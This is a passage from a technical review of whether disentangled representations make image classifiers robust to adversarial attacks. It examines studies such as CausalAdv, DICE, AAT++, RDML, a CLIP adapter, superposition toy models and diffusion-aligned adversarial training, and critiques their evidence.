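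CausalAdv and DICE are the fairest pair to compare because they share an architecture and a training attack and have nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's separation is 0.90 and DICE's is 0.20, yet their accuracy drops are similar, at 28.7 and 29.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the difference in separation is smaller, but the difference between their accuracy drops is larger, at 4.5 points. This comparison shows little sign that separation matters, though two designs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

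The original p-value also assumes twelve independent networks, but the study used four designs, each trained three times. Late in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation rose but accuracy under 40-step PGD fell. Ness and colleagues suggest this may be due to overfitting.

Another of their correlations holds up better. Networks whose confounder signal retained more of the picture's pixels were less accurate under attack. The correlation is −0.73, and still −0.65 without CaaM (p about 0.06). But this too is weak evidence of causation. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's confounder signal retained almost nothing and DICE's retained a good deal, yet their accuracies under attack differed by only 1.4 points.

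The attacks were fairly weak. The study didn't use AutoAttack, its average includes a single-step attack, and its 8/255 budget is less than a third of the usual one for MNIST. The CausalAdv result is still useful for the dispute over that method's robustness. Ness and colleagues adapted the original CausalAdv code, and their 45.4% average on CIFAR-10 is more consistent with the original study's figures than with the far lower ones from Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

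### Keeping robust and non-robust features apart

A more direct test is to change the representation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, tried to separate robust features from non-robust ones so that a model could keep both and lose less accuracy.

Their network has two encoders, which produce a robust code $z_r$ and a non-robust code $z_n$, and one classifier $f$ that can use either or both:

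$$\text{combined: } f([z_r, z_n]) \qquad \text{robust: } f([z_r, 0]) \qquad \text{non-robust: } f([0, z_n])$$

All three paths learn to label clean images correctly. Training then attacks the combined path. If the attack makes that path label a cat as a dog, the robust path learns to answer "cat" for the attacked image, while the non-robust path learns to answer "dog". These different targets push the two codes apart. A stronger version, AAT++, also attacks each single-code path directly.

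On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34, AAT++ gave the combined path 94.1% clean accuracy, close to the 95.1% of an ordinary network. The robust path had 39.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the same as plain adversarial training on a half-clean, half-attacked mixture, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.7% compared with 90.0%. With a smaller ResNet-18, the robust path was slightly worse on both measures.

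The method would remove the trade-off only if the combined path were robust as well as accurate, and its training gives little reason to expect that. The combined path never learns the right label for an attacked image, and half of its input comes from a code that training has made sensitive to attacks. One experiment seems to show robustness, but its reported results are inconsistent. AAT++ correctly classified 67.1% of an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, which would mean it got about 40% of the attacked ones right. The same table gives 4.6% for a rival method with 86.8% clean accuracy, which would have scored at least 43% from the clean images alone. Either the mixture wasn't equal or some of the numbers are wrong.

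In an example from Wang and colleagues, seven features each independently indicate the right class 80% of the time. An attacker can reverse the four weak features but not the three strong ones. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time on clean data and never right under attack. A vote of the three strong features is right 89.6% of the time in both cases. (The study's own figures, 94.4% and 88.0%, leave out some terms of the binomial formula.) The trade-off remains even though the features are perfectly separated, because the weak features improve accuracy on clean images but reduce it on attacked ones, and the model must classify images that could be either.

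A detector could make that decision. Wang and colleagues flag an image as attacked when the robust and non-robust paths predict different classes, and then use only the robust path. Their detector was right 68.8% of the time with AAT++. An attacker who knew the rule could look for changes that make both paths predict the same wrong class.

### Autoencoders, multiple views and a CLIP adapter

Researchers usually study disentanglement in variational autoencoders. Ganguli and colleagues built one, Aux-VAE, that learns from simulated galaxy images and some of their true factors, such as radius. When trained with all five factors, it had an LDS of 0.88, compared with 0.48 for $\beta$-VAE, a standard unsupervised method. The two models reconstructed clean images about equally well.

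They then attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM and measured how closely the rebuilt images resembled the inputs. $\beta$-VAE was the most vulnerable. These models only rebuild images, so the test doesn't measure clean or robust classification accuracy. FGSM is also a weak attack because it takes only a single step. Aux-VAE also had information that $\beta$-VAE lacked. That information may matter more than disentanglement, because when training left out three important factors, Aux-VAE did relatively poorly under attack even though its LDS was still 0.81.

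Multi-view learning classifies an object from several views, such as different sets of features computed from one photograph. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RDML, which uses a mask to divide each view into a clean part and an adversarial part. A second network repairs what it can of the adversarial part. The mask comes from a model that has already trained on attacked examples, so RDML includes a form of adversarial training.

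The attack was 10-step PGD at 8/255 on one randomly chosen view. On PIE, a set of face images, RDML had 89.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 73.7% for the best competing method. On clean images, RDML had 97.8% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the best competitor. However, the two RDML figures seem to come from separate models, since training took 500 epochs in the clean setting and 400 in the adversarial one. If so, the clean accuracy of the robust model is unknown.

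Removing the disentangling step from RDML lowered its accuracy under attack on PIE from 89.0% to 5.4%. Several methods with no defence did better than 5.4%, one of them reaching 73.7%, so the rest of RDML apparently can't function without that step, and the experiment doesn't measure what disentangling adds to a working model. On Scene, another of the image datasets, the same change lowered accuracy under attack by only 2.5 points. The baselines are also doubtful. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy under attack of one rival, ETMC, from 40.3% to 1.5% on PIE, which suggests that ETMC's training failed.

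The last case uses CLIP, a model that links images and text. In *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a theoretical result that CLIP's image features are a linear mixture of the true latent factors. They undo the mixture with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions in which the data are statistically independent. The resulting classifier, CCA, learns new classes from a handful of labelled images.

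With 16 images per class, ICA raised fine-tuned CCA's average clean accuracy over 11 datasets from 75.95% to 77.6%. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.05, fine-tuned CCA's accuracy was 35.5%, compared with 33.2% for fine-tuned Tip-Adapter, an earlier method. This 2.3-point gain can't be credited to disentangling, because CCA also differs from Tip-Adapter in how it uses text, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test the version without ICA under attack.

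For the version without fine-tuning, disentangling probably contributes nothing. It classifies an image by its similarity to stored examples, and the similarity between features $a$ and $b$ is a function of

$$(aU)(bU)^\top = a\,UU^\top b^\top$$

where $U$ is the ICA matrix. The standard algorithm builds $U$ in two stages. The first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the second rotates them to make them as independent as possible. The rotation cancels out of $UU^\top$, so only the rescaling can affect this part of the model. Yet the version without fine-tuning gained even more over the matching version of Tip-Adapter under attack, scoring 31.8% against 25.5%. The rescaling or the use of text must account for that gain.

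### Robust training makes codes easier to take apart

Even if disentangling a model's representation doesn't make it robust, the two could still be linked because making a model robust disentangles its representation. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is one reason to expect this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small models became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, though it leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

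Adversarial training reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis' small models. They measured superposition using each model's weight matrix $W$. Each stored feature has a length of about 1 in $W$, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of stored features. If that sum is 60 in a model with 20 dimensions, the model holds about three features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust model.

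Robust models often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Vulnerability also dipped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same axis, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

Gorton and Lewis studied real networks using sparse autoencoders, which approximate each code as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. When the length of the list and the number of features per code are fixed, a larger reconstruction error suggests that the network has more features tangled together. They compared ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the error was lower for the more robust networks.

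However, a lower error could also simply result from adversarial training discarding non-robust features, because a code that carries less information is easier to describe, however it is arranged. In the extreme case, a collapsed network with a constant code would be trivial to describe.

The 2026 study *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports a method that made the classifier's codes easier to describe and also improved accuracy. The method adds one term to adversarial training, which trains the classifier's code for the attacked image to match a frozen diffusion model's internal features for a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. A small network translates between the two. Each pair below gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy under AutoAttack second, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

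| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Without alignment (%) | With alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62 / 55.27 | 89.18 / 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 / 67.31 | 93.17 / 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 / 71.31 | 95.13 / 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34 / 35.72 | 69.85 / 36.27 |
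| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91 / 49.40 | 74.53 / 51.77 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 / 54.34 | 76.30 / 56.42 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every row. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, clean accuracy rose by 4.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.4, more than any of the causal classifiers gained over its own parent method. With 20 million generated images, the gains shrank to 0.7 and 0.6 points, presumably because those images already contain much of the information in the diffusion model.

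Robust accuracy depends on the type of alignment target. Replacing the diffusion features with those of a network trained to classify noisy images lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% from training without any alignment.

On ImageNet, generated images and alignment both lowered the sparse autoencoder's error, which the study interprets as a sign that diffusion models encourage codes that are easier to disentangle. Clean accuracy also rose, so the lower error can't be explained simply by the codes losing useful information. Another measurement on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. The study counted how many principal components, the directions in which the code varies most, a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Without generated images, alignment raised the number from 14 to 42, so the aligned network spread its information over more directions.

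This result is hard to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis' account of the lost accuracy. If robust training lowers clean accuracy because it allows less superposition, reducing superposition further should lower accuracy more. Here the usual proxy for superposition fell and clean accuracy rose. Either the proxy measures superposition poorly, or a network can reduce the overlap between features without losing ones it needs.

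Neither study shows that easier-to-describe codes cause robustness in real networks. The alignment term rewards similarity to a diffusion model and has no penalty for entanglement, so the easier-to-describe codes may be a side effect. Testing the causal claim would require adding a term that directly lowers the sparse autoencoder's error during adversarial training, then measuring clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy with and without that term.
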